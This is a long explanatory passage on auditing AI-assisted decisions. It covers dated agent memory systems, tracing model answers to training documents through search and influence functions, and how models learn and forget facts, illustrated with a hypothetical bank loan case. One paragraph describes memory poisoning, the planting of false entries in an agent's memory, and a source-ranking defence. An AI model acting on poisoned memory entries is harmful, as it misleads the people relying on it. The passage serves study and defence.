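When a new fact arrives, a model compares it with related facts. If they conflict over the same period, the software gives the new fact priority and records the old one as ending on the date the new one starts. Keeping both periods helps only if the model dates them correctly. Zep instructs the model to date any fact stated in the present tense from the date of the message. If the correction of 15 March read "The firm is solvent", the software would date the firm's solvency from 15 March and end the insolvency on that day. A query in June about 10 March would then return "insolvent", as if the firm had failed and recovered. An auditor could still discover this error by reading the saved correction.

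Zep improves recall of dated facts. Rasmussen and colleagues tested it on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. With GPT-4o writing the answers, Zep scored 62.4 per cent on questions about dates and the order of events, against 45.1 per cent when the model received the whole history. On facts that had changed, Zep scored 83.3 per cent against 78.2. With a smaller model, Zep scored slightly worse than the whole history on changed facts. The experiments did not test the links from facts to their sources, or whether Zep could report what its memory had contained on an earlier date, which is what the regulator needs to know. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for storing dates but ignoring them when it searches.

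Niksarli and Baheti built a search that filters by date and found that it could miss relevant records. Their software fetches the 100 stored versions most similar to the question, then discards those that were not valid on the chosen date. On eight LongMemEval questions about time, this search found the right passage three times, while an ordinary search of current versions found it five times. They attribute the difference to old versions that took up places among the 100 and were then discarded. Eight questions are far too few to measure the size of the effect, but an empty result from such a search does not prove that the store held nothing relevant. An auditor would do better to select by date first.

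Latimer and colleagues describe Hindsight, a memory system that stores facts about the world separately from the agent's experiences, opinions and summaries. An investigator could therefore tell whether "the firm is a poor risk" came from a document or was the agent's own judgement. Each memory includes the event's start and end dates and the date someone mentioned it. With a 20-billion-parameter model, Hindsight scored 79.7 per cent on LongMemEval's questions about time, while the same model given the whole history scored 31.6 per cent. But the paper's definition of a memory has no field for when the system stopped holding it, so the recorded dates alone could not show which memories the system held on a given date, such as 10 March.

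*Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes Engram, a system with a fuller set of fields. Engram keeps the original messages and stores each extracted fact with both time periods, the identifiers of its sources and a pointer to the fact it replaced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar fields for auditing but says simpler methods are enough for most short-lived agents. *Time and Space* points out that existing systems mainly store turns of conversation and are tested on recalling what someone said. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would track corrections in a bank's filings.

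### How the records can mislead

Summaries can separate a claim from its source. Hindsight writes a short profile of each person or company from all the facts that mention it, and rewrites the profile when those facts change. If the assistant had read a profile that combined the firm's accounts with the false filing, a search of the log for the filing's identifier might find nothing, even though the claim was in the context. Hindsight also merges new details into an agent's description of itself. In Latimer and colleagues' example, "I was born in Colorado" becomes "I was born in Texas" after a user supplies the new birthplace, and the merged text no longer mentions Colorado. An auditor would need every past version of a summary and a list of the facts behind each one.

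Re-indexing can change search results even when the documents stay the same. To search by meaning, software splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers. If the bank changes the passage length or the model that produces the numbers, the same query may return different passages. The blog article *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks* therefore warns against replaying an old decision on today's memory. Moving documents to a new database can also give every row a new recorded date. SurrealDB's *Tri-temporal model* describes an agent memory that keeps the date it first recorded a belief separate from the database's own write history. With both dates, the bank could move its records in April without appearing to have received the filing then.

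A supplier can replace the model behind a product name without telling the bank. In one test of LEDGER, the experimenters switched the model that extracts and looks up facts from GPT-4.1 mini to the larger GPT-4.1 halfway through a simulated 540 days. The store needed no conversion, and accuracy in the second half was 95.4 per cent, compared with 92.0 per cent when the smaller model was used throughout. A bank that did not log model versions could easily overlook a similar change. LEDGER logs the dated version name that the supplier returns with each response. This identifies the model much better than a product name does, but the bank still has to trust the supplier to report it correctly.

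Even with the same model and inputs, a rerun may give a different answer. The LEDGER experiments used a temperature of zero, which is meant to make the model choose the most likely next word every time, and a fixed random seed. Across three runs of the same 512 questions, the verdict on the answer still changed at least once for 12 questions with LEDGER, and for 8 with a version that also searches the original messages. If the regulator reran the loan request in June and the assistant recommended approval, that single result would not show that the log of 10 March was false. Repeated runs would give the regulator a better idea of how often the original inputs lead to a refusal.

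Extraction errors can make a record show the wrong date for when a system first received a fact. LEDGER failed 47 of the 512 questions in its main test. In 16 of these failures, the question concerned a date before the first value the software had extracted, because it had missed an earlier statement that was terse or indirect. The user had already supplied the fact, but the structured record suggested that the system did not yet have it. An investigator should therefore check the original messages before concluding that a system had not received some information by a given date.

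LEDGER guards against invented entries by checking that each extracted value appears in the source text. The check can still accept a value from a negative sentence or from a sentence about something else, so "the firm is not insolvent" might produce the entry "insolvent". Such a check would not have caught the Companies House error of 2009 either, because the court order did wind up a company, but a different one.

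Someone may also plant a false entry, which security researchers call poisoning. LEDGER defends against this by ranking user messages, tool results and code changes above documents, and documents above the assistant's own statements. A lower-ranked source cannot replace a value from a higher-ranked one, but LEDGER keeps the conflicting claim for auditors. In 67 test questions, an outdated document or a guess by the assistant contradicted the user. LEDGER answered 62 correctly, and the system that sends the whole history answered 31. These contradictions were simulated mistakes, not attacks, and they came only from sources ranked below the user. A false tool result would still override the user, and a correct new document could not replace a user's outdated statement. Ranking would probably not have helped the bank, because the false filing came from an official register, which most rankings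 would place near the top.

### What a complete log leaves open

If the bank avoided all these problems, its log would show exactly what text the model received on 10 March, but not which parts of it the model relied on. In LEDGER's results, when the model received the whole history, that text included at least one outdated, later or less trusted value for 249 of 512 questions. Only 65 answers contained a value that the test counted as wrong, so the model often received such a value without repeating it. In five of LEDGER's own failures, the software gave the model the right evidence, but the model declined to answer.

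## Tracing an answer to the training documents behind it

Suppose the regulator reruns the loan request of 10 March without the filing in the context, and the assistant still states that the firm is insolvent. Either the claim came from the weights or the model guessed it. If the bank had fine-tuned the model on register filings in early March, the bank's training records could show that the false filing was among them, but not whether the model got the claim from that filing, got it from another document, or produced it without drawing on any document that mentions the firm.

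An investigator can search the training text for the words of the answer, or use the model's weights to estimate which documents made the answer more likely. Both approaches require the training text, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Without it, they must rely on statistical tests.

### Searching for the words of the answer

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the complete training data of the institute's OLMo models for long stretches of an answer that appear there word for word. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) put the data for one of these models at 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

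An index called a suffix array makes the search fast. The software builds it before any search by sorting every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the answer, the software looks up where the answer, from that word on, would fall in this order. The longest match is at one of the two entries on either side of that point, so the software only has to check those two. Finding a place in a sorted list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons, because each comparison halves the part left to search.

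The software repeats this search from every word of the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It then multiplies together the frequencies of the words in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which are mostly long or unusual phrases. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the tests. For each match it fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. Finally, it ranks the documents by BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores documents higher for sharing words with a query, especially rare ones. The search and retrieval took 4.46 seconds on average.

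Because of these cut-offs, a document can be in the training data without appearing in the results. If the bank's answer contained a stock phrase from insolvency notices, OLMoTrace might show ten notices about other firms. An auditor checking whether the training data contains a particular filing should search for its text directly.

If the list of training data is accurate, a match proves that the model was trained on the matching text, but not that the document caused the answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model solved a math competition problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the training data. A model that had learned to do such calculations could have written the same line even if that line had not been in its training data. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence that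 the output is true.

The absence of a match is weak evidence too, because small changes in wording defeat an exact search. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested this with program code in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 code samples and replaced some of the repeated names in each fragment with random strings, as a model might rename variables to suit a user's project. They scored each search method by its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the true source in the results. On 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace scored 44.3 per cent, 45.3 points below their own method.

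Each renamed variable had cut a long match in two, and the short pieces occurred in many other files. The rival method uses a neural network to select 100 similar files, then compares sets of hashes taken from short overlapping stretches of code, so one changed name affects only a few hashes. OLMoTrace did better on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed word. Prose has the same problem. If the bank's assistant wrote that "the applicant has gone bust", the sentence would share no long phrase with a filing that named the firm and used legal terms.

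*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by starting from questions with known answers. It searches FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million web documents used to train a family of small models called nanochat. For each question, BM25 fetches 100 documents and a program checks them for the answer. A language model then reads the 256 words on either side of the answer and judges whether the passage actually answers the question.

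The final check matters because many matches are coincidences. For 73.9 per cent of 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, the answer appeared in at least one fetched document, but only 66.2 per cent of the questions passed the check. For 10,570 questions about Wikipedia passages, the figures were 78.9 and 70.9 per cent. In one coincidental match, the question asked whom a Justin Bieber song was about, and the search found the answer, Rihanna, in a passage about Icelandic musicians.

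To check the labels, Gu and colleagues put the questions to a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters. It correctly answered only 0.8 per cent of the Google questions for which they had found no supporting document, compared with 19.6 per cent of the others, so the search had probably missed few documents that mattered. Exposure again did not guarantee a correct answer, as the model failed on about four-fifths of the questions whose answers were in its training data. In all but the smallest models, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for those found in one to five.

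### Estimating how much a document changed the model

The direct way to find out whether a document caused an answer is to train the model again without it. Repeating this for every document would take as many training runs as there are documents. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, state it in this form, apart from the notation:

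influence(d, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here *d* is a training document and *q* is the query, the question together with the answer under investigation. The gradient g(d) lists, for each weight in the model, the rate at which the model's loss on *d* (its prediction error) would change if that weight increased slightly. The gradient g(q) is the same list for the query. The Hessian, *H*, is a table with a row and a column for every weight. It describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. H⁻¹ is the inverse of *H*, and the raised T means to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results.

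To derive the formula, suppose training ended at the weights with the lowest average loss, where the pulls of all *n* documents on the weights cancel out. Removing *d* takes away its share of the pull, g(d)/n. The weights then shift until the remaining pulls cancel out again. The size of this shift depends on the curvature, and the shift equals H⁻¹g(d)/n. Multiplying it by g(q) gives the change in the loss on the query. The formula leaves out 1/n because it is the same for every document and does not affect their ranking. A positive score means the model would predict the answer less well without the document, so the document made the answer more likely.

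In an example model with only two weights, the query gradient is (1, 2), and *H* has 2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a gradient by *H*⁻¹ therefore halves its first entry and divides its second by four. Document A has the gradient (2, 0) and document B has (1, 4).

A: H⁻¹g = (1, 0), so influence = 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1.0
B: H⁻¹g = (0.5, 1), so influence = 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5

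Document B has more influence on the answer. Without the Hessian, the scores would be 2 and 9, which would exaggerate B's lead. B acts mainly on the second weight, where the curvature is greater, so a change there increases the loss on the rest of the training data more.

The assumptions behind this argument don't hold for language models. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and then the estimate is not well defined. The usual fixes make the inverse computable but change what the score measures. Even the true effect of removing a document varies with the random details of a training run. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of removing documents or changing their weight.

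Size is another obstacle. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

| Method | Treatment of the curvature |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores it and compares the two gradients directly |
| TRAK | Compresses the gradients by random projection and estimates curvature from their products |
| TrackStar | Similar to TRAK, but also plays down features common to all the queries and scales every gradient to the same length |
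| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Build the curvature of each layer from two much smaller tables; EK-FAC adds a correction |

The largest test is of TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training text in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked the passages with TrackStar and, separately, with BM25, which does not use the model. The top ten passages included one that stated the fact for 51.5 per cent of the facts with TrackStar and 84.5 per cent with BM25.

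Chang and colleagues then gave the finished model one more training step on each top-ranked passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's passages raised that probability by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.83. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact. The passages that most affected the model were often not the ones a person would cite as the source.

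Some of the passages TrackStar chose make sense as clues. When the model was asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, it correctly answered Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was about another man called Alemayehu. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages were noise, such as a page about a gaming podcast for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

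The extra training step measures how a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from how it changed the model during the original training. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned very common facts early, and that the passages stating them had little further effect by the end. An influence score computed from the final weights could therefore understate the role of a document used early in training.

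### Checking the estimates by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods against models they had trained with and without the relevant sentences. They chose facts linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, that appeared together at least ten times in the training text. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer above all the alternatives in three different phrasings. The researchers then deleted every sentence containing both names, and any containing only one unless that name was very common, and trained a new model on the rest.

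Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, from 18.8 per cent, for models trained on a general collection of text, and by 3.2 points, from 20.5 per cent, for models trained on Wikipedia. These are net figures, because the deletions also improved some answers. For example, with Warsaw gone from the text, the model was less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. The losses were modest even without those gains. Judging by the percentages, the full models had learned about 113 and 660 of the facts, and the new models lacked 52 and 261 of these. The new models therefore still answered correctly on more than half of them, even after the deletion of the sentences that should have taught them. The filter may have missed sentences that used unusual forms of the names, and the models may have guessed some answers from related text.

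This result complicates the regulator's task. Even if the false filing contributed to the assistant's answer, the assistant could still call the firm insolvent after the bank deleted the filing and retrained the model, because the model might have other support for the same answer.

When the new models did lack a fact, deleting the sentences was the cause, so a good influence method should rank those sentences near the top. At best, 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names in the general collection, and 26 per cent in Wikipedia. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top-ranked sentences contained only one of the two names and 19 per cent contained both. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short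 text a large weight.

A tracing method may be right to return a sentence that contains only one of the names, because a model that has often read about Paris is more likely to answer "Paris", whatever the question. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that such indirect support can have real effects, although they studied grammar, not facts. For 15 grammatical patterns, they removed influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. The retraining took about 5,700 hours of processor time, even though the models and datasets were far smaller than commercial ones.

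An auditor therefore cannot treat a list of influential documents as a list of sources. A document may rank highly because it states the fact, because it makes one of the names more familiar to the model, or because the estimate of its influence is wrong. An auditor can check whether the document states the fact by reading it, but only retraining the model without it can show whether it affected the answer.

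### Why influence methods miss documents that state the fact

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark called CATT to find out why these methods fail. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a function with a made-up name always returns a certain value. The model could not have learned these facts earlier, so the researchers knew which documents it had learned them from. They could then change one property of the training data at a time.

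If *N* documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among the *N* highest-ranked documents. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall on the invented functions fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding decoys, which had the same format as the question but described a different function, reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because the function names were unique.

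Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the standard methods' practice of scoring a document by averaging the scores of all its tokens. In a document of 200 tokens, perhaps ten state the fact. If those ten each scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the document would average only 0.05, and an irrelevant document with slightly positive scores throughout could rank above it. Averaging only the ten highest token scores would give the relevant document a score of 1.

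The usual loss also plays down the tokens that matter most. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the standard loss is −log p. Yu and colleagues replace it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

gradient of standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

The standard gradient includes a factor of (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token. The new loss removes this factor, so for a token predicted with a probability of 0.99, the standard gradient is only a hundredth the size of the new one. A small gradient is useful in training, because the model has little more to learn from a token it already predicts well. In tracing, it hides evidence, since the model may predict the token well because it has learned the fact.

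In one test with decoys and 50 documents per fact, simple gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all test conditions, the combination improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

The new loss also helped on an older benchmark with real facts, where the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With TRAK's ranking, accuracy fell by 8 per cent under the original loss and by 40 per cent under the new one, so the documents ranked highest under the new loss mattered more. Choosing the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark. Yu and colleagues tested only one-token answers, and an investigator of a real case would have no known sources to help choose how many tokens to keep.

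An auditor's choice of method also affects which documents rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Document rankings agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, but little between methods that used different kinds. The bank's expert and the regulator's expert could therefore produce different lists without either having made a mistake.

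### When keyword search does better

BM25 has an advantage whenever the question and the source share a rare name. A question about the firm in the loan case would contain its name, which might appear in only a handful of filings, and BM25 would rank those first. An influence method has to find the same link through compressed gradients that also reflect the document's style, format and other topics. BM25 is designed to find text that resembles the question and answer, which is usually where a fact is stated, while influence methods are designed to find text that changed the model. A test that counts only documents stating the fact will therefore favour BM25.

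Keyword search does worse when the wrong documents share the same words. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more they supported a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", than a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". Since the two statements differ only in the country, the keyword method BM25 could only compare mentions of France with mentions of Germany, and it did worse on facts than the best influence methods.

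In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) included such look-alikes in their test. They further trained nine models on 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles and variants of them. Some variants were "anti-documents", which kept an article's subject and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. In the loan case, the correction of 15 March would be much like an anti-document, since it names the same firm as the false filing and discusses the same insolvency but cannot be the source of the claim.

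The researchers trained a ranking model to tell true sources from look-alikes and compared it with eleven methods that search by similarity of wording or meaning. On average across all models and question types, the best search method put a true source in the top ten for 37.3 per cent of questions, and the trained ranker did so for 52.2 per cent. On plain questions the figures were 55.7 and 77.2 per cent, but on indirectly worded ones they were only 12.0 and 17.7 per cent.

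Li and colleagues trained the ranker on questions whose true sources they already knew. An investigator would first have to create such questions for the model being investigated. The comparison also left out BM25 and influence functions, so it does not show whether the ranker would beat them. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports an answer, but caution that it does not prove the document caused the answer.

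### Naming a source when many documents taught the same fact

Even a perfect measure of influence can mislead when a claim appears in more than one document. Suppose two reports both state that the firm is insolvent, and either alone would have taught the model the claim. Removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, so neither has any influence when measured by removal, even though the model would not have learned the claim without at least one of them.

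Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this effect without approximating the Hessian. They trained 1,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 short question-and-answer records. They defined the influence of one record on another as the second record's average loss in models trained without the first, minus its average loss in models trained with the first. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 were 100 originals and four altered copies of each, with one token of the answer changed in each copy.

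Unique records had an average influence of 1.41 on the model's prediction of their own text, compared with 0.50 for records with near-copies. Each copy appeared to matter less, even though the models had learned the repeated text better. A standard measure of overlap between the models' answers and the original wording was 0.36 for records with near-copies and 0.07 for unique ones.

A document's low score is therefore poor evidence that its content did not affect the model. The other scores can reveal whether it has near-copies. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-copies. When the top documents in a ranking have almost equal scores, an investigator should check whether they say the same thing. Meeus and colleagues found natural near-duplicates in a well-known image collection by looking for this pattern.

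Sometimes it makes more sense to trace an answer to a group of documents than to a single one. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied passages about animal welfare that volunteers had added to Wikipedia. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on 118 of these passages and 118 unrelated ones, repeating the training in five random orders. They then estimated each passage's influence with MAGIC, a method that works backwards through the recorded steps of training rather than relying on the final weights alone. For questions about companies and animal welfare, the ten most influential passages in every run were all ones the volunteers had added. For other questions about the same companies, only four to six of the top ten were, which is about what chance would give.

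The finding about the group was stable across runs, but the order of the passages within it changed. The finding is also narrower than the paper's conclusion that such edits measurably shape how language models treat a topic. The unrelated passages did not discuss animal welfare, so any text on that subject might have had the same effect. Brazilek and colleagues also added the passages through their own fine-tuning, so this part of the study cannot show what the model had previously learned from Wikipedia.

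Some groups have no clear boundary. Gurioli and colleagues limited their study to code that was copied or had only its names changed, because a more heavily altered fragment may generalise from many files and have no single source. A general belief, such as that firms which file their accounts late are often in trouble, may also have no single source.

The bank could test a group of documents directly, because a fine-tuning dataset is often small enough to train on repeatedly. It could delete only the filing, then delete the filing and every credit report and news item that repeated it, and retrain the model several times in each case. If only the larger deletion stopped the assistant from calling the firm insolvent, the claim came from the group, and no single document was necessary. Provenance records might then show that every document in the group drew on the filing of 2 March. The regulator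 could name that filing as the origin of the claim, and 2 March as the earliest date the model could have been exposed to it, without deciding which copy the model learned it from.

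## When a model learns a fact and when it loses it

A training record can show the regulator that the bank fine-tuned its model on the false filing on 6 March, but not when the model became able to repeat the claim or whether it still could when the bank released the model on 9 March. A model can gain and lose the ability to answer a question several times in one training run. Training after release can add some facts and displace others, and a developer may also try to remove a fact.

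### Matching training steps to answers

During training, a model processes text in batches, and each batch changes the weights once, in what is called a step. A developer who keeps a record of the data's order can look up the steps at which the model processed a document. With checkpoints from before and after those steps, the developer can ask both versions of the model the same question. The order of the steps doesn't depend on when documents were published, so a model may process an article from 2024 before one from 2015.

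In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models on English Wikipedia for such comparisons. The models have 170 million to 1 billion parameters, with about 4,000 saved checkpoints in total. They also labelled the people, places and things mentioned in each of 10.5 million passages, using hyperlinks and two programs that work out what a name or phrase refers to. A search by label for the Buffalo Bills football team therefore finds passages that call it only "the team" and leaves out those about the city of Buffalo. For 66 to 80 per cent of the things tested, searching by label found more correct passages than searching for the name itself.

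Gottesman and colleagues then questioned a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. They treated a fact linking two names as learned if the model correctly answered at least one question about it, and they counted the passages in each interval that mentioned both names. The model learned more of the facts that appeared often, but it also forgot more of them. It forgot 5.2 per cent of the facts that appeared in over 1,000 passages and learned 8 per cent of those that appeared in ten or fewer.

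The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when each step changed the weights least. Timing also varied by subject, with learning peaking later for questions about countries than for questions about religion. An investigator therefore can't use the number and position of the passages alone to calculate when a model learned a fact. The models were small and answered only 7.4 per cent of the full question set. Also, a passage that mentions two names may not state the fact that links them.

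### Gains that reverse

*Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts during pretraining and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised the probability slightly, and the gain then faded unless the fact appeared again.

A model's recall of a real fact can be similarly uneven. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool for viewing a model's predictions at successive checkpoints. In one example, Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, completes the sentence "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the top answer at step 8,000, lost that place for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and held it again at the end of training, at step 143,000. It was the top answer at only 10 of 38 checkpoints, although some of the 38 date from the first few hundred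 steps, when the model had learned very little.

The probabilities changed less drastically. The probability of "Tokyo" was almost zero before step 1,000, 3.0 per cent at its later low point at step 32,000, and 8.2 per cent at the end. "Tokyo" lost first place partly because the common word "the" became more likely in the middle of training. A test that checked only the top answer would record that the model had forgotten the capital of Japan, even though the probabilities show that it had kept part of what it had learned.

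### Recall and recognition

The date also depends on the form of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 facts in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, at 105 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. If the model drew on a single store of facts, then a fact *f* should become available in format *t* by this point:

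latest expected checkpoint = max(A, B)

Here A is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gets *f* right in any other format, and B is the first at which it reliably gets at least a quarter of all facts right in format *t*. For example, if the model can answer an open question about the capital of France at checkpoint 30 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 40, it should pick Paris from a list by checkpoint 40.

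In 47.9 per cent of 1,031 such cases, the fact had not appeared by the expected checkpoint. The figure was 50.3 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model, though it fell to 33.5 per cent under a stricter definition of "reliably". Facts the model could already produce in its own words usually carried over to other formats better than facts it could only pick out or judge.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight finished models on invented facts. Every model could judge whether a statement of a fact was correct before it could recall the fact in answer to an open question. Elhelo and colleagues found that competence at true-or-false questions came late in training, but their model was learning to handle the question formats as well as the facts. Davidson and colleagues started with models that could already handle both formats.

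When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher. When they rewrote the training sentences to give a new answer, the models gave that answer to open questions but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If the bank fine-tuned its model on the correction of 15 March, the model might answer "solvent" when asked about the firm's position and still answer "yes" when asked whether the firm was insolvent.

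### What date can be given

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, argue that there may be no clear yes-or-no definition of learning a fact. A model can answer correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at a later one, or make an educated guess from related facts. They instead estimate the probability of a correct answer from *x*, the number of training sentences that mention both names in the fact. For their best model, which has 360 million parameters, the fitted curve is

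P(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^0.12

This curve puts the chance of a correct answer at 12 per cent for a fact with no matching sentences, 34 per cent with ten, 49 per cent with a hundred and 62 per cent with a thousand. It is only a rough guide, since the model got 85 per cent of the facts with 1,024 or more matching sentences right. The curve describes groups of facts and can't show when the model learned a particular one.

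A defensible date for when a model learned a fact is therefore a time range based on a specific test. The bank might report that its model correctly answered one of ten questions about the filing at the 2 p.m. checkpoint on 6 March and eight of the same ten at the 3 p.m. checkpoint. It should also report the wording of the questions and any later checkpoint at which the score fell.

The regulator may not need this history to find out what the model could answer on 10 March. The model's weights stayed fixed after the release on 9 March, so if the bank kept that release, an examiner could question it in June without the document store. The examiner should ask each question more than once and in several formats.

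Even if the checkpoints are gone, the finished model may still carry traces of the order in which it learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on six similar datasets, one after another. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity distinguished names learned early from names learned late about 90 per cent of the time. The result comes from one small model trained in clearly separated stages, and the classifier recovered the order of learning but not calendar dates.

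### Training after release

In continued pretraining, a developer trains a finished model on newer general text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six models on web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, then tested them on questions from daily news. They report that five of the six improved even on questions about events from before the cutoff, and that none showed catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier knowledge.

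Individual answers changed more than the averages show. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, the model that gained most went from wrong to right on 26.0 per cent and from right to wrong on 9.3 per cent. Some of these changes probably come from guessing, since a guess is right half the time. On multiple-choice questions about later events, the corresponding figures for the same model were 11.8 and 6.0 per cent. An overall improvement therefore doesn't show that an updated model kept a particular fact.

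An update can also teach a model old facts. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the web addresses in the newer collections had already appeared in an earlier one. If a model first answers a question about a 2022 event after a 2025 update, the update may have contained an old page about that event.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, questioned three models after every pass through about 9,000 updated Wikipedia pages. The training loss fell steadily while the models learned, lost and relearned facts about the same people and places. In a longer test of 100 passes, recall peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed, although the loss stayed low. Training loss therefore does not show when a model learned a fact. These models also became worse at unrelated tasks, whereas Öncel and colleagues' models kept nearly the same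 average scores on general tests. One possible reason is that Mousavi and colleagues repeated a small collection many times, while Öncel and colleagues used billions of words of varied text.

### Writing facts one after another

A developer might instead train a model on single facts as they arrive. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one at a time. In one version they repeated a single statement of each fact in two layouts, and in the other they used 24 varied examples of each fact, such as rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts in the first version and 46 per cent in the second.

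In a separate test, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on one fact and then on ten others. How well it retained the first fact depended mostly on the training data for the later ones. The model answered 8 to 9 per cent of questions about the first fact if the later data used repeated statements, and 44 to 48 per cent if it used varied examples. How they had presented the first fact made no clear difference. An investigator who wants to know why a model no longer gives an answer therefore needs the data for every later update, including updates on other subjects.

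They also measured how much of each fact's original gain survived. If L₀ is the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact before training on it, L₁ the value just afterwards and L₂ the value after all twenty facts, then

share retained = (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

For instance, if the log-probability rose from −30 to −10 and then fell to −16.2, the model retained 13.8 of the 20 points gained, or 69 per cent. This was also the median share retained in 54 cases in the repeated-statement version where the model failed every question about a fact. In 69 per cent of the wrong answers in these cases, the model gave content from a fact written later.

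The model could therefore fail every question about a fact while still assigning a statement of that fact a much higher probability than it did before training. O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as the model losing access to the fact rather than the fact being erased, but they measured only one sentence per fact and did not show that the answers could be recovered. The updates also damaged the model more generally, which may explain some of the failures.

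### Removing a fact and checking that it is gone

Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never processed certain text, for example after someone exercises a legal right to erasure. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the text. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, which takes much less computation but doesn't guarantee that the text's influence is gone.

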